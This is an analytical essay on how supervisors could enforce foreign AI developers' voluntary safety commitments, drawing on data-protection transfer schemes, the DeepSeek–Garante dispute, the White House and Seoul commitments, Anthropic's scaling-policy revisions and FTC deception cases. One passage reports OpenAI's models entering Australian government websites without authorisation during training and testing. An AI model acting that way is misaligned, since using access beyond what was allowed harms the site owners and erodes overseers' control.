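# Enforcing the published AI safety commitments of foreign developers through self-regulatory instruments

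## Why foreign developers are hard to bind

A published safety commitment is an AI developer's public statement of what it will do to limit serious risks from its models. A developer may promise, for example, to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, or to report what the tests found. The most detailed kind is the safety framework, which sets out the developer's risk thresholds, tests and safeguards. Companies make most of these promises voluntarily, and they offer their models in many countries where they have no headquarters and sometimes no office.

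European data protection authorities faced a similar difficulty earlier. They wanted foreign firms to handle Europeans' personal data by European standards, but no treaty obliged most of those firms to do so. The authorities came to rely on arrangements in which a firm commits to the standard through a public declaration, internal rules, a contract or a certificate, and a public authority then holds the firm to it. Whether such arrangements could bind foreign AI developers to their safety commitments depends first on why those developers are hard to bind.

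### A promise made in China, a user in Italy

In December 2024, DeepSeek, an AI developer from Hangzhou, and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the signatories promised to red-team their models (have testers attack them to see what harm they can do), to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for security. Within weeks, millions of people, including Italians, had downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot.

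Suppose that DeepSeek then offered Italians a new model without having run the tests. Nobody has shown that it did, but the rest of the example is real. The Chinese industry alliance that led the initiative could reproach a member, and the ministry that guides the alliance could do much more, but neither answers to Italian users. Enforcement would therefore fall to an Italian or European supervisor, meaning a public authority that can investigate and penalise. Supervisors include data protection authorities, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the attorneys general of the American states and the EU AI Office. The Italian or European supervisor would need a rule in its own law that the broken promise violates, and some means of making a company in Hangzhou obey.

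Italy has already tried to enforce rules against DeepSeek, though on privacy rather than safety. On 30 January 2025 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the two companies behind the chatbot to limit their processing of Italian users' data with immediate effect. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, a response it called entirely unsatisfactory (Garante privacy, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). The order did not stop Italians from using the chatbot. The app was no longer available in the app stores, but people who had already downloaded it could still use it, and the website remained open to everyone (Longo, *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*). The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers to point out the offence, but it could not demand a block,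 because Italian law requires providers to block pirated content and illegal betting but not services that breach privacy law.

### Making rules and enforcing them

The Garante had a law that covered DeepSeek but could not make the company comply. International lawyers distinguish the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. *Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007) calls the first legislative jurisdiction and the second enforcement jurisdiction, which is the power to impose consequences by force, such as the loss of liberty or property. Between the two is judicial jurisdiction, the power to determine whether someone has broken the rules. American lawyers call the three jurisdiction to prescribe, to adjudicate and to enforce, and distinguish them because different limits apply to each.

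A state's power to make rules extends well beyond its borders. It may regulate whatever happens on its territory, whatever its nationals do anywhere and, under the effects doctrine, conduct abroad that does harm at home. The Permanent Court of International Justice accepted a version of this doctrine in the *Lotus* case between France and Turkey, over a collision at sea. The American Law Institute's restatement of US foreign relations law, as extracted in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, recognises a state's power to make law for conduct with "a substantial effect within its territory". Lawyers disagree about how far the doctrine covers effects that are economic or consist of information, since a website can have effects in every country at once. Oxman nonetheless finds that some courts apply it rather broadly to the internet.

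This power has few firm limits. The restatement requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, but Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, regrets that its drafters did not define the phrase further. He also doubts that customary international law requires states to weigh their own interests against those of other countries before legislating. The EU's Court of Justice declined to weigh such interests in its 1988 *Wood Pulp* competition judgment.

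A failure to test does not quite fit a doctrine about harmful effects, because an untested model may not have hurt anyone yet. European legislators can rely more simply on the fact that the company offers its service to people in the EU. Article 3(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy statute, already extends the law to foreign firms on that basis. An EU rule on pre-release testing could do the same, so DeepSeek's argument that European law does not apply to it is weak.

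A state needs another state's consent to enforce its rules on that state's territory, even where nobody disputes its right to make those rules. Italian inspectors may not search an office in Hangzhou, and an Italian bailiff may not seize money from a Chinese bank account. The Garante could not expect a Chinese court to enforce its decisions either, since Oxman notes that courts rarely apply the administrative, criminal or tax laws of other states. Courts do often apply foreign law in civil cases, which gives a promise written into a contract some advantage over a regulator's fine. Otherwise, the supervisor has to rely on whatever the firm keeps or needs in the supervisor's own territory. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, commissioned a legal study of this problem, *Study on the enforcement of GDPR obligations* (2023).

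A foreign developer is one whose headquarters and main assets lie outside the supervisor's jurisdiction. OpenAI is therefore foreign to a supervisor in Brussels, and DeepSeek is foreign to supervisors in both Brussels and California. Foreign developers vary widely in how much of their business a supervisor can reach. Longo contrasts DeepSeek, which has no seat in Europe, with the large American technology companies, which have European bases and a lot of European revenue to protect, and tend to comply eventually, if slowly.

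OpenAI's disputes with Australia and Florida in September 2026 give an idea of how a foreign government's leverage over a developer can differ from a domestic one's. OpenAI's models had entered four Australian government websites without authorisation during training and testing. The company apologised to Australia and promised that its chief strategy officer would appear before a government committee, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Florida had by then sued OpenAI and was seeking a preliminary injunction, and its demands included a bar on new models without additional safeguards. The two disputes are separate, so the comparison is only suggestive.

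### What a treaty would add, and what states use instead

A state can give the missing consent in advance by treaty. China could agree to recognise Italian decisions against Chinese developers, to help Italian officials gather evidence, or to enforce a shared testing standard itself. States have made treaties of this kind for private disputes, such as the Hague conventions on civil procedure.

Governments have been slow to agree on AI safety, and even on the older subject of data. Singer found in January 2025 that the United States and China had made little progress towards a bilateral agreement on the most capable models, and he described company promises as temporary scaffolding until governments build something permanent. Stalla-Bourdillon (2024), in *Relational Trustworthiness for Cross-Border Data Flows*, doubts that the Council of Europe's modernised treaty on data, Convention 108+,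 can extend beyond a small group of like-minded countries, and recommends that governments also encourage companies in different regions to adopt common standards directly. Trade agreements have done no better, according to Yang's *The Emerging Model for Harmonizing Cross-Border Data Transfer Laws*, which finds their provisions on data mostly abstract and the positions of the EU, China and the United States far apart.

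This difficulty explains the interest in self-regulatory instruments, in which a firm writes or adopts its own rules and public law gives them effect. (Some scholars would call this co-regulation and keep "self-regulation" for schemes that industry runs alone.) The firm's consent cannot replace its government's, so Italian inspectors would still have no right to enter DeepSeek's offices in China even if DeepSeek agreed. But a firm can agree to give the supervisor some means of enforcement. It might name a liable local party (a person or company inside the jurisdiction that answers for its breaches), grant a right of audit by contract, or accept a place on an official list that it would not want to lose.

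### Why data protection supplies the examples

Firms do not usually volunteer for this, but they have done so in data protection because European law gives them a reason. The GDPR forbids the transfer of personal data out of the EU unless an exception applies. One exception covers countries whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate, of which there were fifteen by July 2024 on Yang's count. The finding for the United States covers only firms that self-certify under a special framework. For recipients elsewhere, the law allows transfers under safeguards that include binding corporate rules, standard contractual clauses, approved codes of conduct and approved certification. Lawyers call these safeguards transfer instruments, meaning legal tools that allow personal data to leave a jurisdiction on condition that the recipient keeps to a standard.

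Suppose a manufacturer in Milan wants a company in India to run its payroll. It may not send its employees' details until the Indian company has accepted a safeguard, usually the standard clauses, which are model contract terms that bind the recipient to the main European duties. The Indian company signs because it wants the customer. If it later breaks the clauses, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, can order the manufacturer to stop sending data. The Indian company then loses the business, and the Garante has not had to enforce anything in India.

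The ban therefore binds a firm inside the jurisdiction to put pressure on a firm outside it. Yang observes that European standards come to govern conduct in other countries in this way, without those countries' agreement. China has since adopted a comparable method. Its Personal Information Protection Law requires the individual's consent before data leave the country, plus a further safeguard such as an official security assessment, a certificate or a standard contract. No other field has as many instruments built for the same purpose, or as long a record of how supervisors have used them.

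The DeepSeek case also shows a limit of the comparison with AI. DeepSeek's chatbot collects data directly from users in Italy, so there is no Italian manufacturer for the Garante to instruct. A supervisor that wanted to use the same method for AI safety would have to find something else that foreign developers want and the supervisor can withhold.

### Five parts of an enforceable promise

An instrument of this kind needs five parts if it is to bind a foreign firm:

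1. A specific promise, precise enough for an outsider to tell whether the firm has broken it.
2. A reason to make the promise: something the firm gains by giving it or loses by refusing.
3. A legal hook, which is the rule that turns a voluntary promise into a duty a supervisor can enforce.
4. A way of checking whether the firm has done what it promised.
5. A sanction that reaches the firm without the help of its home government.

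Each of the five parts is useless without the others, and DeepSeek's promise to test its models has problems with all of them. First, its wording is loose. The summary in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, refers to "rigorous model testing". DeepSeek could run a few tests of its own choosing and call them rigorous, and even a supervisor with full legal powers would struggle to prove otherwise. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which mostly Western companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are somewhat firmer. Singer describes their main purpose as getting companies to set red lines and decide in advance what they will do if a model crosses one.

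DeepSeek probably signed because of its position in China, where a ministry's backing gives such initiatives weight. Signing had no consequences for it in Italy. If the Italian parliament made all published commitments enforceable and offered nothing in return, DeepSeek could withdraw its own, and developers that had not yet made any commitments would have good reason not to make them.

Google's dispute with British lawmakers shows how hard it is to enforce a commitment with no law behind it, even against a company with a large London operation that a British authority could easily reach. Google signed the Seoul commitments, then released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without the usual safety document and published a six-page version three weeks later. Sixty lawmakers accused it of breaking its word, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach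 of trust’*; Google maintains that it kept its commitments. When a member of parliament asked about the case, Feryal Clark replied for the government that it expected all signatories to stand by their agreements. Her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), mentions no penalty and no rule for deciding whether Google had broken its commitments. In California, a similar complaint can rely on a statute. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argues that OpenAI may have broken state law by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

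DeepSeek may well have kept its promise. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reports that, according to a person familiar with the matter, the company had evaluated its models for severe risks, but that Chinese developers, unlike American ones, do not publish such findings. An Italian supervisor therefore could not tell whether DeepSeek had broken its promise. Outside testing does not yet solve this problem. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* notes that even the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluates advanced models only on a voluntary basis.

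DeepSeek's website stayed up after the Garante's order of January 2025, even though the order had a clear legal basis and the breach was easy to see. DeepSeek did later come to terms with a different regulator, the Italian Competition Authority (2026), which closed a consumer protection case in April 2026 without finding an infringement after the company agreed to warn users that its chatbot can produce false information. The commitments are binding, and DeepSeek has 120 days to comply before it faces possible fines, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

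Most of the five parts were in place this time. DeepSeek promised to display a permanent notice in Italian below the chat window, and avoided an adverse finding by doing so. The Consumer Code provided the legal basis, and anyone with a browser can check whether the notice is there. No one has tested whether Italy could collect a fine from a company with no seat in Europe. A notice is also far cheaper to provide than a programme of safety tests, and far easier to inspect, because the tests take place inside the company before it releases the model.

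## What AI developers have promised and how far they have kept it

AI companies have made many safety promises since 2023, some to governments and some in their own published policies. DeepSeek's promise to test its models rigorously is one of the vaguer ones. Others specify an act and a date, so anyone can see whether the company has kept them. Companies have a mixed record of keeping their promises so far, and outsiders cannot check much of it.

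### Who has promised what

In July 2023 seven American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). Of the sixteen, only Cohere, from Canada, and Stability AI, from Britain, came from outside the United States.

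The companies agreed to red-team their models, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the trained parameters that would let a thief run the model. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Finally, they promised to research risks to society and to work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

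The first seven companies limited their commitments to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed its rivals could argue that the commitments did not apply to its models. When eight more companies joined, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each signatory's own best model.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 had broader international participation. Seven of the sixteen original signatories had their headquarters outside the United States, according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*: Cohere in Canada, Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung Electronics in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai in China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025. The signatories promised not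 to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

DeepSeek made its promises separately, in the Chinese commitments of December 2024. A European supervisor that wanted to enforce Chinese developers' promises would therefore need at least two texts, the Seoul commitments for Zhipu and the Chinese commitments for DeepSeek.

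The promises of September 2026 came from American companies. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Such evaluators and auditors could check promises that the public cannot, provided they may report their findings to someone with the power to act.

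### How the White House signatories scored

The White House did not define what would count as keeping the commitments or set up a system to monitor them. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote their own test. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, and gave a company one point for each indicator that its published documents showed it had met. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for instance, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

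The researchers gathered documents published up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole group settled the disagreements. The average score was 53%.

| Company | Joined | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
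| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 47% |
| Cohere (Canada) | September 2023 | 43% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 40% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
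| Stability AI (UK) | September 2023 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

These figures come from the study's detailed score sheet, which differs slightly from its text. The text gives Palantir 37%, and the average for protecting model weights is 17% in the abstract but 23% in the results. Both discrepancies come from three points for weight security that Palantir has in the score sheet but not in the text. Scale AI's score also differs by one point. The text's overall average of 53% matches the score sheet.

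The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The companies that signed first also did better than those that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments more closely. If so, the scores are weak evidence of whether signing changed anything. Both foreign signatories scored below average, but two companies are too few to support a conclusion about foreign developers.

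Companies did best where compliance was easy or good for business. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every risk category in the commitments, and only they showed that they shared non-public information with the government. For protecting model weights, ten companies scored zero on the score sheet and eleven scored zero on the stricter count.

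### What public evidence cannot show

A supervisor could not fine Apple for scoring 13%. A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public proof, and a company may have done the work without publishing anything about it. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish. Some companies also have good reasons not to publish, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them.

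The scores can be too generous as well. Fourteen companies received the full score for marking AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct conflicted with it.

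Some companies have published accounts of how they met the commitments, but Wang and colleagues did not always accept them. Meta counted publishing information about its models as information sharing, but the researchers required something beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

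The two scorers agreed on only 76% of their judgements before discussing their differences, even though they had the same documents and indicators. The researchers blame much of this disagreement on the wording of the commitments, and a company facing a penalty could make the same argument. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that companies report publicly on what they have done.

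### Progress on the Seoul commitments

The Seoul signatories' commitment is easier to verify, because a safety framework is a public document. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also counts twelve: Anthropic, which published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven companies that have since adopted similar ones.

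There were sixteen original Seoul signatories, so by Williams and Freund's count, at least four of them had not published a comparable framework by March 2026, more than a year after the deadline. This figure is rough because it depends on which documents Williams and Freund regarded as similar. It also measures only whether a framework exists. Google, for example, already had one when it was in dispute with British lawmakers over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

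Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes a harsher view. He rates the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the companies' own policies together against six standards from political theory, and finds that they fail four, including accountability. Companies choose what to disclose, and no outside body can impose consequences on them or make them justify their decisions. Rost did the rating alone, and he acknowledges that another analyst might judge borderline cases differently. But his finding on accountability is hard to dispute, because it follows largely from the commitments being voluntary.

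### Which promises an outsider can check

The promises that outsiders can check most easily are those to do a particular thing by a particular date. In *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, Mistral, Zhipu and the other signatories promised to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. Anyone could have checked the day after that summit whether Zhipu had published one. Similarly, Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) to publish a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. If seven months pass without one, Anthropic has broken its promise. A supervisor would find it much harder to decide whether a report published on time was candid.

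Other promises take effect only when a condition is met. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A model counts as highly capable if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. To show a breach, an outsider would need to know what the company's unreleased models could do, what it knew about its rivals, and how strong its safety argument was, all of which Anthropic judges itself. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model with unmanageable risks has the same weakness, and each company also sets its own risk threshold.

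Many promises only state an intention. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals such as "moonshot" research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, but promises to report openly on its progress. A company that misses such a goal breaks a promise only if it fails to report the miss or never meant to try. DeepSeek's promise of "rigorous model testing" is worded so loosely that it roughly fits this category too.

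The easiest promises to check mostly concern documents. Whether a company holds back a dangerous model matters far more to the public than whether it reports on time, but a supervisor would need access to the company to check whether it had held a model back. A law that enforced only promises with deadlines would still have some value, since regular reports give the supervisor material for further questions.

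### How Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally consisted of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have matching safeguards in place. Otherwise it would pause training or delay the model's release. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that general pledge.

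According to Williams and Freund, the first version of the old pledge allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version was broader and let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

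Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company keeps its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, but stronger protection of model weights against theft by governments becomes a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic now promises to delay a model only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its close competitors can show this and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. In return, it added the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. It also promised an outside review of a Risk Report, but only when the report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information.

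Anthropic's main reason for the change, given in the introduction to the new policy, is a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) adds that some safeguards the old policy would eventually have required may be impossible for any company to put in place alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need government help. Governments had also moved more slowly than the company had hoped.

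Anthropic had also found it difficult to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing the tests does not prove that the risk is high. The company supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. The old policy made this worse, as Williams and Freund explain, because a company that has to pause when its model crosses a threshold has a reason not to conclude that the model has crossed it.

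Critics mostly accept that Anthropic could not have kept the pledge, but they object that other people had relied on it. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises it had benefited from, which made later promises by Anthropic and other companies harder to believe. He quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, who had once rebuked a sceptic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks that Anthropic should never have published the old policy, was right to abandon it, and should still answer for having done so.

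Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not match them. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself to its commitments. Habryka's account of his private conversations rests on his word, but Hubinger's comments were in writing, and Karnofsky's concession supports the critics. Readers had good reason to think the pledge was firmer than its exceptions allowed.

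Williams and Freund disliked the new version of Anthropic's framework at first but later changed their minds. They had never thought a pause likely, and they would rather a company state honestly what it will do than make a pledge it would not keep. They still worry that other developers, many of whom modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken theirs without becoming more transparent. Anthropic also continues to set its own goals and judge its own progress.

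Nobody in this dispute has shown that Anthropic released a model in breach of the old pledge. It withdrew the pledge in advance, which even thezvi considers better than silently breaking it later. A supervisor with the power to punish broken promises might therefore have had no case. Places such as California and the EU now require frameworks by law, but these laws do not by themselves solve this problem, because Anthropic addresses them in a separate compliance document and still calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

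Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. Some of the changes in version 3.4, of July 2026, make it stricter. The company must now disclose the existence of every redaction in a public Risk Report, and it says it would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations that its specific promises do not cover. Other changes loosen the policy. In February Anthropic promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance, but by July it was promising them to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest.

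Anthropic's board must approve each revision in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's own governance. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. The company could therefore withdraw a promise on the day it would otherwise have broken it, and a supervisor could hold it to the earlier version only under an outside rule, such as a minimum notice period.

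## Self-certification enforced through deception law

An American company that joins the EU–US Data Privacy Framework cannot drop its promises as easily as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It promises to follow a set of privacy principles, and in return businesses in the EU may send it personal data. It may leave at any time, but it must then return or delete the data it has received, keep applying the principles to that data, or protect it by another approved method.

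The Framework, which began in July 2023, is the third such scheme. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first two, Safe Harbor (2000) and Privacy Shield (2016). All three rely on self-certification, in which a firm publicly declares that it meets a standard and the declaration is entered on an official list. The FTC is the main supervisor in all three. It has no general federal privacy law to enforce, so it relies on deception law, the part of consumer protection law that penalises misleading statements by businesses. A company that publishes a promise and then breaks it may have misled the people who relied on it, whatever the promise concerned, so deception law could also apply to AI safety commitments.

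### How a company joins

Suppose that the manufacturer in Milan hires an American payroll company instead of an Indian one. If the American company is on the Framework's list, the manufacturer can send it employees' details without standard clauses or any other safeguard. The company gets onto the list in six steps, which the European Commission's *First periodic review of the functioning of the adequacy decision* (2024) sets out:

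1. It confirms that it is eligible. Only companies that the FTC or the US Department of Transportation can investigate may join, which leaves out banks, insurers and most non-profit organisations.
2. It writes a privacy policy that commits it to the principles, and sends the draft to the US Department of Commerce.
3. It names an independent body to hear complaints. Most companies may choose between a private dispute service and a panel of European data protection authorities. A company that receives employees' data, as the payroll company does, must choose the panel for those data.
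4. Commerce staff check the draft, and check that the company has registered with the dispute service or paid the panel's fee.
5. The company publishes the policy and the Department adds it to the public list. From that day it may receive data under the Framework.
6. It certifies again every year. The Department sends three reminders, the last of them a day before the deadline, and takes the company off the list if it lets the certification lapse.

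None of these steps requires an official to visit the payroll company and check how it stores salary data. By July 2024 the Department had certified more than 2,800 companies and rejected 33 applications.

Joining is voluntary, but the company's public commitment then becomes enforceable under American law. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department branch that runs the Framework, explained this in a letter about extending it to Britain. An Italian employee whose bank details are mishandled can complain to the payroll company, which has 45 days to answer, then to the panel, and as a last resort to arbitrators. The FTC does not settle individual complaints. It uses them to look for patterns and gives priority to cases referred by European authorities, as the FTC (2023) told the European Commission in a letter.

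The panel can give the company binding advice, but only the FTC can penalise it. The Framework therefore lacks one of the five parts of an enforceable promise, a sanction that works without the help of the firm's home government, and relies on that government's cooperation instead. This could suit a European supervisor worried about OpenAI, but it would not work against DeepSeek unless a Chinese authority agreed to do what the FTC does.

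### What counts as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC defined deception in a policy statement of 1983, and the FTC (2016) later restated the definition in a single sentence. It has three elements:

- There is a representation, an omission or a practice.
- It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it would probably affect what consumers do or decide about a product.

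The FTC has to show only that a claim was likely to mislead people, not that any consumer believed it. Its policy statement also lists "failure to perform promised services" as an example of a deceptive practice (FTC, *Policy Statement on Deception*), so breaking a promise about future conduct can count as deception, just as a false statement of fact can.

The FTC applied the test to a false claim of certification in its 2019 decision against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested data from tens of millions of Facebook users. According to Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019), the company still claimed to participate in Privacy Shield after letting its certification lapse. That claim was the representation, and it was likely to mislead a reasonable reader because it was untrue.

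The FTC presumes that an express claim is material. Without that presumption, materiality could be harder to prove, because few people can have cared whether Cambridge Analytica was a member of Privacy Shield. The FTC (2019) explained the presumption when discussing the company's promise to app users that it would not download their names. Because the promise was express, the commissioners did not need to inquire separately into how reasonable consumers would interpret it. National Law Review's *FTC Opinion Holds False Express Privacy Claims are Material* reports that they also found the Privacy Shield claims false and material. One of those claims concerned the company's duties on leaving Privacy Shield. The company had not confirmed that it would keep protecting the data it had received as a member.

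When it announced the decision, the FTC noted that Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint. The case is weak evidence of how the presumption would hold up against a solvent company with good lawyers, because nobody contested it. The facts were also unusually easy to establish. The FTC can prove a false claim of membership with little more than the company's website and the official list, but to prove that a member misused data, it has to find out what happened inside the company.

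The FTC can also apply the test outside these schemes. It recently settled with the dating app OkCupid, which it had accused of sharing users' information in a way that the app's privacy notice did not disclose (Inside Privacy, *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice*). Section 5 covers practices that involve material conduct in the United States even when the affected consumers are abroad, and the FTC may use the same remedies for them as for domestic consumers. Certification adds a precise set of principles that the company has publicly adopted, and a reason for adopting them.

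### The Galexia studies

The World Privacy Forum's *Commerce and International Privacy Activities* reports that the European Commission asked for studies of Safe Harbor in 2001 and 2004, and that both found shortcomings. The 2004 study examined a tenth of the members and found that fewer than half had posted policies reflecting all seven of the scheme's principles.

Chris Connolly of Galexia, an Australian consultancy, then checked every member in *The US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2008). He downloaded the list on 17 October 2008, removed duplicates and lapsed members, and looked for each remaining company's privacy policy. He assessed the policies against only one of the seven principles, which requires an independent and affordable way to resolve disputes.

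| After removing | Entries left |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the full list) | 1,597 |
| Duplicates, irrelevant entries and lapsed members | 1,109 |
| Members whose policy he could not reach or did not mention Safe Harbor | 925 |
| Members whose policy did not name a dispute service | 646 |
| Members with a dispute service that was too expensive, or with claims about outside services that were untrue or out of date | 505 |
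| Members that required a password or a request before showing their policy | 354 |
| Members with unauthorised seals or false claims of official certification | 348 |

Some of these criteria are debatable. Connolly rejected 107 members because their dispute service charged too much and 151 because they did not display their policy openly. But even if he had accepted all of those, no more than 606 of the 1,109 members would have passed, or about 55%. The study is weak evidence of how companies treated data, because Connolly read their websites and did not inspect their systems, so a company's policy could have been better or worse than its practice.

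He also found 206 organisations that falsely claimed on their websites to be members. More than half of the false claims were over a year old. Private certification schemes, such as TRUSTe's, vouched for 36 of the 206. The FTC later brought a case against TRUSTe over its certificates.

The missing policies also created a legal problem, because the FTC could act only if a company had made a public promise to compare with its conduct. Connolly quotes a specialist who doubted that the FTC would have jurisdiction over companies that never published the statement the scheme required. An AI developer that publishes nothing would likewise be harder for the FTC to pursue than one that publishes a detailed safety framework.

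The Commerce Department thought much more highly of the scheme. It had claimed in 2007 that the EU regarded Safe Harbor as a "Gold Standard", although Connolly found no other evidence that the EU did. The FTC responded by bringing cases against six companies in 2009 for false claims of membership. Connolly thought that his research was partly responsible for the cases. But in *EU/US Safe Harbor* (Connolly, 2013), his notes for a hearing at the European Parliament, he complained that the FTC had picked small companies and imposed no real sanctions, while some household names went on making false claims.

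His count of false membership claims rose to 331 in 2010 and 427 in September 2013. By then the scheme had grown to just under 3,000 members, and he put the share of membership claims that were false at one in seven. The 2008 figures give about one in six, so false claims had grown roughly in line with the scheme. Disclosure had improved, with over 90% of members now having a public privacy policy, although more than 30% still failed to give details of their dispute service.

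The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, argued that European companies would also suffer if the EU ended Safe Harbor, according to IAPP's *Study Indicates EU Cos. Active in Safe Harbor Would Suffer*. It counted more than 150 of them among the active participants. This was a good reason to repair Safe Harbor rather than abolish it, but it was not evidence against Connolly's findings about compliance.

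### What the FTC enforced

The FTC's list *Privacy Shield and Safe Harbor Enforcement*, which runs to 2022, contains 65 cases. Their order and file numbers suggest that 39 concerned Safe Harbor and 26 concerned Privacy Shield, though the list does not sort them by scheme.

| Scheme | Participants | FTC cases |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor (2000–2015) | 1,109 in October 2008; under 3,000 in October 2013 | 39 |
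| Privacy Shield (2016–2020) | Fewer after one year than the present Framework had | 26 |
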